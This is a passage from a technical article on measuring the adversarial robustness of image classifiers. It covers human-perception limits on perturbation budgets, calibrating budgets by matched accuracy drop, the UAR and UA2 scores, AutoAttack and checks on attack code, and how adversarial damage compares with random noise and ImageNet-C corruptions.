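| ℓ2 size of the change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
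| Model accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each human accuracy figure is based on 12 to 40 answers, so the exact point where accuracy starts to fall is uncertain, but the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is far below it. At a size of 16, however, a model can keep its original answer on a picture that people can't identify, which is hard to call a sign of good vision.

### Time, screens and questions

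Human limits also depend on the trial setup, including how long people look. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures with changes of 32/255 for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, then covered them with a noise pattern. Viewers chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on originals or on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, so loss of image quality alone can't explain the effect. Without a time limit, people generally gave the original label.

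Gaziv and colleagues, by contrast, found that viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Their attacks used robust networks, and the pictures came to resemble other animals. A mistake that disappears when people look longer shows how much change people tolerate in a hurry, which may matter for a driver, but it doesn't show that the correct label has changed.

The question people are asked matters as much as the time they are given. Answering "Is there a car?" is much easier than naming one of 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the limits of Hu and colleagues probably allow too much change for finer distinctions. A short list of answers can also lead people to choose a label they would never have come up with on their own, as may have happened in Fort's lecture.

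Elsayed and colleagues fixed the monitor, viewing distance and lighting, but participants in online studies use their own devices, and a change that is obvious on a large monitor may disappear on a phone. *SCOOTER* includes a colour blindness test and a check that participants understand the task, which removes some unsuitable viewers but doesn't standardise participants' screens.

To find out whether a budget preserves labels, a tester should therefore attack the model at several budgets and show the resulting pictures to people outside the team, with no time limit. Viewers need the full list of classes and a "cannot tell" option. The sample should include attacked pictures that the model got right, as well as some unaltered pictures so that the tester can subtract ordinary mistakes. A defensible ceiling for that model is the largest budget at which people still give the original label about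 as often as they do without an attack. A more robust model needs a new trial, because attacks on it may change what people see at a smaller budget.

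## How can a reference attack be used to set and check a threshold?

Trials with human viewers are slow, so testers sometimes measure perturbations by how much they lower a model's accuracy. They run a reference attack, meaning an attack with fixed settings, against one particular network and compare other perturbations with the accuracy loss it causes. This helps most with perturbations that have no common unit. Blur has a radius, an occluding dot has a diameter and an ℓ∞ attack has a budget in 255ths, but each of them lowers the network's accuracy.

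### Matching the loss of accuracy

Matched drop means setting several kinds of perturbation so that each costs the same model the same accuracy:

1. Choose a reference model, freeze its weights and measure its accuracy on unperturbed test images. Suppose it is 88%.
2. Choose a reference attack and fix everything about it except ε, including the number of steps and restarts.
3. Choose a target loss, say 10 points, so the model should keep 78% under attack.
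4. Start with one budget that is too small and one that is too large, such as 0 and 4/255, and run the attack halfway between them. If accuracy at 2/255 is 55%, the budget is too large, so try 1/255. If that leaves 80%, try 1.5/255. This procedure, called bisection, halves the interval each time and ends when the loss is close enough to 10 points.
5. Repeat the search for the strength of every other perturbation, using the same model, images and target.

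Bisection works only if a stronger setting always does at least as much damage. This is true of the worst perturbation within ε, but a real attack can get stuck at a larger budget and do less damage, and the effect of noise varies with the random draw. A tester should therefore fix the random seeds and try a few settings on either side of the threshold that bisection finds.

In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) used matched drop to compare an ℓ∞ attack with six natural perturbations: elastic deformation, occlusion, Gaussian noise, wave distortion, colour saturation changes, and blur. Their reference model was a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to each of five datasets. The reference attack took ten steps and resembled PGD. They tuned all seven perturbations to lower accuracy by 10 points, and the standard deviation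 of the drops within each dataset was at most 0.26 points.

A 10-point loss is not equally severe on every dataset, because the networks started from different error rates:

| Dataset | Error before | Error after a 10-point loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes (50 animals) | 5.2% | 15.2% | 2.9 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.1% | 22.1% | 1.8 times |
| Stanford Cars (196 car models) | 13.5% | 23.5% | 1.7 times |
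| Large Attribute Dataset (230 classes) | 16.3% | 26.3% | 1.6 times |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 18.8% | 28.8% | 1.5 times |

Gulshad and colleagues then retrained the networks on each kind of perturbation at its matched strength. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed images for every dataset except CIFAR-10. It also made the networks less accurate under natural perturbations, sometimes doubling the original 10-point loss, as with occlusion on the bird pictures. Training on natural perturbations mostly preserved accuracy on unperturbed images and also helped against the attack. It removed the whole loss on birds and cars and cut it to 2 or 3 points on the Animals and Large Attribute datasets. Training on elastic deformation, occlusion or wave distortion gave the best protection against unseen perturbations.

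Earlier work by Laugros and colleagues had found no such transfer in either direction. Gulshad and colleagues attribute the difference to their matching, but they didn't test this explanation by repeating the experiment with unmatched settings. When they cut the attack from ten steps to five and readjusted ε to restore the 10-point loss, most results barely changed, but some on the bird pictures changed more.

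The formula for the target counts changed answers, but the experiments match accuracy. On the bird pictures, almost a fifth of the answers were wrong to begin with, and changing one wrong answer to another counts as a change but does not lower accuracy. Anyone who copies the method has to say whether they match changed answers or accuracy.

### A fragile reference model gives a tiny budget

When a tester chooses the perturbation budget ε to produce a target drop in accuracy, the result depends on the reference model. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, attacked ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. An undefended network classified 86.7% of unperturbed images correctly but lost at least 60 percentage points at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The best adversarially trained network classified 76.2% correctly at 4/255.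 A tester who wants accuracy to fall about 10 points below 86.7% would therefore choose a budget near 4/255 with the trained network as the reference, but one well below 1/255 with the undefended network.

Gulshad and colleagues also used undefended ResNet-152 networks, so their budgets were probably tiny, though they don't publish the values. Their finding that natural training protects against attacks may therefore hold only for very small attacks, and it provides little evidence about robustness at 8/255.

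Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, needed a budget at which a short attack would leave some robustness to measure across 42 pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into features for other software to use. For ℓ∞ they chose 0.375/255, less than a tenth of the customary ImageNet budget. A budget this small can separate fragile models, but it is below the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record, so it doesn't describe an attacker who has to submit such a file.

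To compare models at a common budget, the tester has to calibrate ε once, on one frozen model, and publish both that model's weights and the resulting ε. If each model under test were its own reference, every model would lose exactly 10 points, and the only informative result would be the ε at which each one did so.

### Budgets scaled to what trained models withstand

Kang and colleagues calibrate on adversarially trained networks to avoid fragile references. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), explains that an attack with a large budget uses all of it only against a strong defence. Images made by attacking an undefended network are therefore a poor guide to how much distortion a budget allows.

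Their score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), compares a model with networks that had the advantage of training against the attack in question. The yardstick is adversarial training accuracy (ATA). For an attack A and a budget ε, this is the highest accuracy that any network in a series trained against A keeps when A attacks it at ε. The training budget may differ from ε. The score averages over six budgets:

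UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Here Acc is the accuracy of the model under test. According to OpenAI, a score near 100 means that the model performs about as well against an unforeseen attack as a defence built with prior knowledge of that attack.

Kang and colleagues choose the six budgets in a way that extends matched drop from one point to a whole curve:

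1. The smallest candidate is the largest ε that hardly hurts an adversarially trained network. On ImageNet-100, its accuracy must stay within 3 points of the 87% that a normal network reaches without attack.
2. The largest candidate is the smallest ε that either pushes the trained network below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
3. Between these limits they double ε repeatedly and compute the ATA each time.
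4. From the results they pick the six budgets whose ATA values are closest, in total absolute difference, to those of the ℓ∞ attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 (in 255ths).

The table gives the ATA values, in percent, for four of the eight attacks. JPEG perturbs the compressed form of an image, Elastic warps the image, and Fog adds haze in a pattern that the attack optimises.

| Attack | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ |
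|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 |
| JPEG | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 |
| Elastic | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 |
| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 |

The match is good for the first four budgets and poor for the last. At ε₆, a trained network has 64.7% accuracy against Fog but only 1.1% against JPEG.

For ℓ∞, the six ATA values add up to 362.8. The undefended network has a UAR of 7.3, so its six accuracies add up to about 26.5. Its accuracy at the smallest budget, 1/255, can be no higher than that total, so it lost at least 60 points there. The best ℓ∞ score, 89.1, came from a network trained at 16/255. No single network in the series reaches 100, because the ATA values take the best network separately at each budget. A network trained with a better method could exceed 100, since the ATA values reflect the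 methods and network designs of 2019.

Kang and colleagues also averaged UAR over six attacks that a developer is unlikely to have trained against: ℓ1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor (a pattern of synthetic stripes). These are the scores of networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks:

| ℓ∞ training budget | UAR against ℓ∞ | Mean UAR against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
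| 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improves the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowers the mean by about 5. Testing with ℓ∞ attacks alone would not show this loss. Training against ℓ2 attacks gave a higher mean, 50.7.

The calibration took a lot of compute, but Kang and colleagues published the budgets and the ATA values, so scoring a new defence takes six runs per attack and no adversarial training.

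### Why the later version dropped the yardstick

A 2023 revision of the paper, listed under its original date as Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, replaced UAR with a plain average called Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy:

UA2 = (1/|𝐀|) × Σ Acc(A, ε_A, f), summed over the attacks A in 𝐀

The set 𝐀 contains eight attacks, f is the model under test, and ε_A is a fixed budget for each attack. Each budget has a low, medium and high version, with medium as the default. No adversarially trained network appears in the formula.

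Kaufmann and colleagues checked the medium budgets with people instead. Four raters labelled each picture from a list of choices, and the majority label was correct for 95.4% of the clean pictures and 91.2% of the attacked ones. Accuracy was lowest, at 80.2%, for Glitch, which shifts the colours in horizontal bars. Raters marked 16% of the Glitch pictures as corrupted or ambiguous, so the budget for that attack may be too large.

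These trials show a problem with matched drop. People correctly classified 91.4% of pictures under the Wood attack, which overlays a grain of concentric rings, and 93.0% under Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons. A network adversarially trained at 4/255 kept 47.9% accuracy against Wood but only 2.5% against Kaleidoscope. The network had to choose among more classes than the raters did, but this was true for both attacks. Matching the drop on this network would have reduced the Kaleidoscope budget until the two attacks did equal damage, which would have hidden a weakness that people don't share.

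In a plain average, an attack that reduces almost every model's score to zero barely affects the ranking, so the easier attacks decide which model comes first.

### Strength of the reference attack

If the reference attack misses failures within its budget, the tester needs a larger ε to reach the target loss, and the threshold comes out too high. Kaufmann and colleagues provide an example. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled pictures, first with 50 steps of PGD and then with two stronger attacks:

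| Attack | ResNet-50 at 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | DINOv2 at 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.8% | 38.9% | 23.9% | 16.7% | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| APGD-CE | 46.2% | 37.9% | 22.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| APGD-CE and APGD-T | 43.6% | 33.8% | 18.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Suppose a tester wants to find the perturbation budget that reduces DINOv2's accuracy to 10%. APGD-CE reaches that accuracy at a budget below 2/255, while PGD still hasn't reached it at 8/255.

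Both stronger attacks come from AutoAttack, the package behind the RobustBench ranking, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It has four parts:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. When progress stalls, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. The loss is cross-entropy.
- APGD-T uses the same search but aims at one wrong label at a time. Its loss divides the gap between the right label and the target by the spread of the top scores, so a model can't flatten the gradient simply by making all its scores larger.
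- FAB-T is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the decision boundary as locally flat, steps towards it and keeps pulling the result back towards the original picture.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, so it can find failures that gradient masking hides from the other three.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it withstands all four of its attacks. The user has no step size to tune, so a budget calibrated with standard AutoAttack is easier for others to reproduce than one calibrated with a custom PGD attack. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) found that the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 98.5% of images, compared with 96.2% for a single run of APGD. AutoAttack can still fail badly against an unusual defence, as it did with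 "ensemble everything everywhere".

*AttackBench*, the comparison of gradient-based attacks from 2024, measures how good each attack is. For every image x, it takes the smallest successful perturbation that any attack a in its pool found:

d*(x) = min over a of d_a(x)

The curve drawn from these distances is the attack frontier, the lowest robust accuracy that the pool has demonstrated at each budget. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) is the share of that damage which one attack achieves:

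AOI(a) = ∫₀ᴱ [ρ(0) − ρ_a(ε)] dε / ∫₀ᴱ [ρ(0) − ρ*(ε)] dε

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy without attack, ρ_a is the robustness curve that attack a produces, ρ* is the frontier, and E is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero.

In the five-image example from the first section, the attack that missed the smallest perturbation for the third image gives a mean distance of 8.6 (in 255ths), and the true mean is 7.6. If the true distances form the frontier, these means are the areas under the two curves. With E = 20 and every image classified correctly before the attack, the index is (20 − 8.6)/(20 − 7.6), or 92%.

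If an attack has an index of 100%, no other attack in the pool did better, but a stronger attack from outside the pool could still lower the frontier. *AttackBench* also limits how many times each attack may query the model. Without this limit, an attack could score higher just by running longer.

### How long the attack runs

To measure how much an attack's running time matters, Huang and colleagues attacked their 42 encoders within an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, using five random restarts per step size, first with 10 steps of PGD and then with 200. They calculated the survival rate as the share of initially correctly classified images on which the correct label still scored higher than every other label after the attack.

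Seventeen encoders lost at least 20 points of survival when the attack ran longer. One of them, ViT-B/16, fell from 60.1% to 8.4%, whereas DINO ViT-S/16 lost 2.0 points. Survival under the short attack did not predict how much survival an encoder would lose under the longer one (rank correlation −0.006). With ViT-B/16 as the reference model, a budget calibrated with 10 steps would therefore be far larger than one calibrated with 200.

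The longer test took 41 GPU-hours instead of about 2, so Huang and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the short test. They found one in a quantity they call drift. Let D₁ be how far a single step reduces the right label's lead, D₁₀ how far ten steps reduce it, and L the reduction that the gradient predicts. Then

drift = (D₁₀ − D₁) / L

Suppose the gradient predicts a reduction of 4, one step achieves 3, and ten steps achieve 5. The drift is then 0.5. A high drift means that later steps did damage that the first step missed, so further steps may well do more. Across encoders, median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with later loss. If a tester could run the long attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones. Choosing by survival rate would find five, about as many as choosing at random.

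Kang and colleagues found only minor differences when they cut the attack on their adversarially trained networks from 200 steps to 50. This lower sensitivity to the number of steps is another reason to calibrate on such networks.

A tester can also turn the method around, and ask how far to restrict an attack before it loses its effect. An ℓ1 budget limits the total change but lets the attacker pile it onto a few pixel values. Shirian and colleagues kept the ℓ1 budget fixed, added a cap c on the change to any one value, and looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept most of its success:

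c* = min { c : S(c) / S(1) ≥ r }

Here S(c) is the attack's success rate under the cap c, and S(1) is its success rate without a cap. The tests used r = 95% and covered six undefended models with three attacks each. In all 18 settings, a cap of 32/255 or less was enough to keep 95% of S(1).

The selected cap depends heavily on r:

| Share of success to keep | Median cap | Compared with the caps chosen at 95% |
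|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8/255 | Tighter in 10 settings, the same in 8 |
| 95% | 8/255 | – |
| 99% | 32/255 | Looser in 16 settings, the same in 2 |

Below 64/255, each cap tested was half the previous one, so even a small change in r could halve or double the result. The median is the same at 90% and 95%, even though more than half of the individual settings changed.

The result also depends on how well the reference attack performs. Against one ImageNet model, APGD succeeded on 63.50% of images without a cap but on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed many failures. The rule selected a cap of 4/255, where success was 67.25%. That is 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate observed, so a tester who compared it with the best rate would have rejected this cap.

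### Checks on the attack code

Some failures of this kind are easy to detect. Besides checking that success rises to 100% as the budget grows, Carlini and colleagues recommend these sanity tests in their 2019 guide:

- An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step.

- An attack that can use the model's gradients should do at least as well as one that can't.
- Further steps should no longer change the result.

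Testing PGD at several budgets would have given reason to doubt its results on DINOv2. When the budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255, DINOv2's accuracy fell only from 16.7% to 14.4%, while the ResNet-50's roughly halved.

All these tests look for attacks that are too weak. They can't detect an attack that breaks the rules. In January 2025, Fort documented such an error in the first version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues on "ensemble everything everywhere". The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each of which measured its 8/255 limit from the previous round's output. When Fort reran the code, the distance from the original picture grew like this:

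| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 20 (maximum possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ distance, in 255ths | 8 | 15.8 | 23.6 | 30.5 | 160 |

The largest possible distance was thus 160/255, or 20 times the limit of 8/255, and one picture that Fort shows had reached 83/255. An attacker can turn any picture plain grey at 160/255, so the near-zero accuracy first reported for the attack did not measure robustness at 8/255. Fort found the problem in December 2024, when his own version of the attack, which tracked the size of the perturbation, gave different results. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the error within days.

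The attack would have passed the sanity tests, because it succeeded almost everywhere. Checking the size of the perturbation would have caught the error in the second round. After the attack finishes, separate code loads the original test image x and the attacked image x′, computes the largest value of |x′ − x|, and rejects the result if that value exceeds ε by more than a rounding error. The code must load x from the dataset rather than from the attack, whose record of the original image was wrong. Shirian and colleagues apply this kind of check to every output, and count a success only if the perturbation satisfies the ℓ1 budget, the cap and the valid range of pixel values.

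If the check fails, the tester has to correct the code and run the attack again. Trimming the oversized perturbations to the limit instead would make the attack look much weaker than it is. Shirian and colleagues tried trimming with their caps on a CIFAR-10 network. One minimum-norm attack succeeded on 91.9% of images when they applied a cap of 16/255 throughout its search, but on only 3.8% when they ran it without the cap and trimmed the result afterwards.

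## How does adversarial degradation compare with degradation from natural noise?

An attack usually does far more damage than random noise of the same size. Suppose an attack that moves each colour value by at most 8/255 cuts a network's accuracy from 95% to almost nothing, while random noise within the same limit lowers it by two points. Even a classifier with a perfectly flat decision boundary would show this kind of gap, because an image has thousands of values and noise almost never pushes them all in the harmful direction at once. A tester therefore needs to know how large a gap to expect before treating it as a sign of a peculiar weakness in the network.

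### The gap that a flat boundary produces

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculated the gap for a linear model. They started from a correctly classified picture with n values and added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value. Let μ be the share of noisy copies the model misclassifies, and d the ℓ2 distance from the original picture to the nearest error.

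1. The boundary is flat, so only movement straight towards it matters.
2. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction. The movement towards the boundary therefore also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many values the picture has.
3. The model fails when this movement exceeds d. The probability is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t.
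4. Solving for d gives the distance to the nearest error:

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

In their example, a model makes 1% errors at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away. The typical ℓ2 length of the noise is σ√n, or 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. Noise about 24 times longer than the smallest adversarial change therefore fools the model only 1% of the time. If each input had only three values, the typical noise length would be 0.17, which is shorter than the adversarial change.

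Dividing the length of the noise by the distance to the error gives the size of the gap:

σ√n / d = √n / |Φ⁻¹(μ)|

The noise level σ cancels out, which leaves only the number of values and the error rate.

| Error rate in noise | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ImageNet at 224 × 224 (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 303 |
| 1% | 24 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 126 |
| One in a million | 12 | 82 |

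The gap between natural noise and adversarial perturbation can be measured as the distance from an image to a typical noisy copy, divided by the distance to the nearest error. At the same error rate on noisy copies, this ratio is seven times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10 because ImageNet's images are larger. Lowering the error rate reduces the ratio only slowly. Even for a linear CIFAR-10 model that fails on one noisy copy in a million, the nearest error is 12 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

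The formula also shows how demanding the usual ℓ2 budgets are. A linear model that withstands every perturbation of length 0.5 on CIFAR-10 can fail on at most one in 3.5 million noisy copies at σ = 0.1. The ImageNet budget of 3.0 requires the same error rate in very heavy noise, at σ = 0.6. Ford and colleagues infer that substantial ℓ2 robustness on ImageNet will probably require a model that is almost perfect in heavy noise or one whose decision boundary is far from flat.

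### The gap under an ℓ∞ budget

Let the linear model's score be wᵀx + b. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε moves every value by ε in whichever direction hurts, which changes the score by ε‖w‖₁. Uniform noise draws each change at random from between −ε and ε. Each change has a variance of ε²/3, and many of the changes cancel out, so the score moves with a standard deviation of only ε‖w‖₂/√3. The attacker's advantage is the ratio of the two:

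√3 · ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ ≤ √(3n)

The advantage is largest when all the weights have the same size, reaching 96 on CIFAR-10 and 672 on ImageNet. Weights that point in a random direction give about 80% of that. If the model uses only one value from the image, noise in different values can't cancel, and the advantage falls to √3.

If an attack at 8/255 can just fool a CIFAR-10 model with equal weights on a given picture, noise would need a range about 41 times as wide, or ±330/255, to fool it on 1% of tries. That is more than the whole scale of a colour value. It is therefore normal for a model with a flat boundary to lose almost all its accuracy under attack but almost none under noise at the same ε.

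Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved a general version of this relation in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. For ℓ∞, the range of noise that fools a linear classifier with a given small probability is the distance to the boundary times a factor of order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The theorem leaves constants unspecified, so it predicts how the gap grows with the number of values better than it predicts the gap's exact size. It also covers nonlinear classifiers if their boundary is nearly flat around the picture.

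### How closely real networks follow the prediction

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula fits them. For each test picture, they looked for the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to find the distance d to the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 they tested an ordinary network, one trained on noisy pictures and one trained adversarially, and on ImageNet they tested ordinary and noise-trained networks. Most results lay close to the line d = 2.33σ. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors further away than predicted.

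Each plotted point is a median over 50 pictures, so single pictures can behave differently. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.25, and a targeted attack found one at 0.19. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. If the indri region had a flat boundary, as the formula assumes, 38% of the noisy copies would have fallen into it. This example therefore supports the formula for the poodle label, but not clearly for the nearest error of any kind.

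For any model that gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This distance is largest when the boundary is flat. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, half of the noisy pictures are at most 0.23 from an error. Ford and colleagues found five networks close to this limit. However, the theorem applies to the noisy copies, and the original picture may be farther from an error than they are.

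The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues withstands small ℓ∞ attacks, apparently because it has learned to round each pixel towards black or white, but it classifies noisy digits less accurately than an ordinary network. With noise at σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. With pepper noise on a fifth of the pixels, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%.

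#### Between noise and attack

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied perturbations between random noise and a full attack. They let an attacker search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, but only within m randomly chosen directions out of n. If the decision boundary is flat enough, this perturbation should be about √(n/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker's. An attacker limited to 1% of the directions should therefore need a perturbation about ten times as long.

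The tests used one MNIST network, one CIFAR-10 network and two ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images each. When the perturbation was optimised over only one percent of the directions, its average length was between 4% and 10% above the prediction. A perturbation can therefore be mostly random and still be dangerous if someone has optimised the small remainder.

These tests are far from pure noise, which corresponds to m = 1. The theorem also requires a flatter boundary as m shrinks, because a ball with a radius of at least 5n/m times the attack distance must be able to touch the boundary without crossing it. The minimum radius is 500 times the attack distance when m is one percent of n, but about 750,000 times for a single random direction on ImageNet. The relation may still hold when this condition isn't met.

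Franceschi and colleagues tested storing pictures with fewer shades, which is closer to everyday degradation. This rounds every value, and the rounding errors behave much like uniform noise. For VGG-19, an ImageNet network, their formula predicts that the rounding step can be about 315 times the smallest ℓ∞ attack before the label is likely to change. The formula contains one fitted constant, which they took unchanged from a linear MNIST classifier. The formula predicted the required number of shades well on 8,000 pictures, and most pictures kept their label with only three bits, or eight levels. If the eight levels are evenly spaced, rounding moves values by up to 18/255, more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

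#### Large random changes that do little

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial attacks with random perturbations. For CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and traffic signs, they trained small networks to tell two classes apart, such as aeroplanes and cats. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks. Whenever an attack fooled a network, they recorded its ℓ2 length and tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long. The table gives results on test pictures. Its last three columns show, among pictures on which the attack worked, the share on which at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations also fooled the network.

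| Dataset | Pictures an attack could fool | Random, up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The low success rates at 2 and 5 times the attack's length fit the theory, but the CIFAR-10 figure at 10 times is surprisingly high. Sutton and colleagues prove that if a flat boundary is a distance d away, a random perturbation from a ball of radius R crosses it with a probability of at most

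½ (1 − d²/R²)^(n/2)

When the noise is ten times as large as the smallest perturbation the attack found (R = 10d) and pictures have n = 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary gives each random try a one in ten million chance of causing an error. Over 2,000 tries, at most 0.02% of pictures should fail, yet 40.6% did. The attack may have missed the smallest perturbation. If the nearest errors were actually 40% closer, more than half of the pictures would fail even with a flat boundary. The boundaries may also curve around the pictures, so that noise in more directions causes errors.

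Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to look for adversarial examples, whereas Ford and colleagues want everyone who tests a defence to report its accuracy in noise. The two positions are compatible because noise about the same size as the adversarial perturbation causes almost no errors, but noise large enough to cause a 1% error rate lets a tester estimate how far away the nearest error should be.

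The two studies differ more on training with noise. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to attacks. Sutton and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy and no significant reduction in the share of CIFAR-10 images open to attack. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, because training can increase the perturbation needed to cause errors and still leave most images open to an attack of some size.

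### What ImageNet-C measures

Gaussian noise is easy to analyse, but a single σ can't describe fog or motion blur. ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmark, instead uses severity levels, which are settings of each corruption program that range from barely visible to extreme. The same level can be much more damaging for one corruption than for another. Fog, for instance, tends to hide an object more than extra brightness does.

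To put the corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a corruption c, with E as the error rate at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = 100 × [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [E_AlexNet(1,c) + … + E_AlexNet(5,c)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages a network's error, as a percentage of AlexNet's, over the benchmark's 15 corruptions, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. Relative mCE first subtracts each network's error on unaltered pictures, so it compares how much accuracy the network and AlexNet lose. The table shows both measures for ResNet-50 on six corruptions, with its actual error rates calculated from the published scores.

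| Corruption | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 71% | 80 | 104 |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 61% | 71 | 89 |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 55% | 77 | 111 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6% | 55% | 85 | 146 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 47% | 77 | 132 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32% | 57 | 62 |

Dividing a model's error by AlexNet's hides how often the model fails. ResNet-50 scores 77 on both pixelation and JPEG compression, although it misclassifies 55% of pixelated images and 47% of JPEG-compressed ones. The division also changes how much each corruption affects the mCE. One percentage point of error on brightness moves the mCE 1.6 times as much as a point on impulse noise, where AlexNet's error is 92.3%, regardless of how often either corruption occurs in practice. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption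 robustness as an average weighted by real-world frequency, but their score gives each corruption's normalized error equal weight.

The mCE also mixes general accuracy with resistance to corruption. In the 2019 results, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. It made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but lost slightly more accuracy to the corruptions. For JPEG compression, its error rose by 23 points, from 24% to 47%, while AlexNet's rose by 17, from 43.5% to 60.7%. Someone choosing a network for a camera cares mainly about the 47% error, while someone studying how compression affects networks cares about the 23-point rise. The relative score is also biased, because a network that starts with more accuracy can lose more of it.

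A larger network in the same study, ResNeXt-101, scored 62.2 and 80.1. These scores date from 2019 and don't show how present networks perform.

How images are processed can affect results as much as the choice of model. The public ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, so each has compression artifacts as well as its named corruption. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained network at the highest level of Gaussian noise. It classified 57% of images correctly when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the public files. Averaged over all five levels, training on noise improved accuracy by 27 points with noise added in memory and by 4 points on the public files. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) mentions that papers have used slightly different versions of the benchmark, and takes its AlexNet errors from another paper. mCE scores are comparable only if they are based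 on the same images and the same AlexNet errors.

### Does robustness to attacks carry over to natural corruption?

Ford and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. These are accuracies averaged over the five severity levels, so higher is better:

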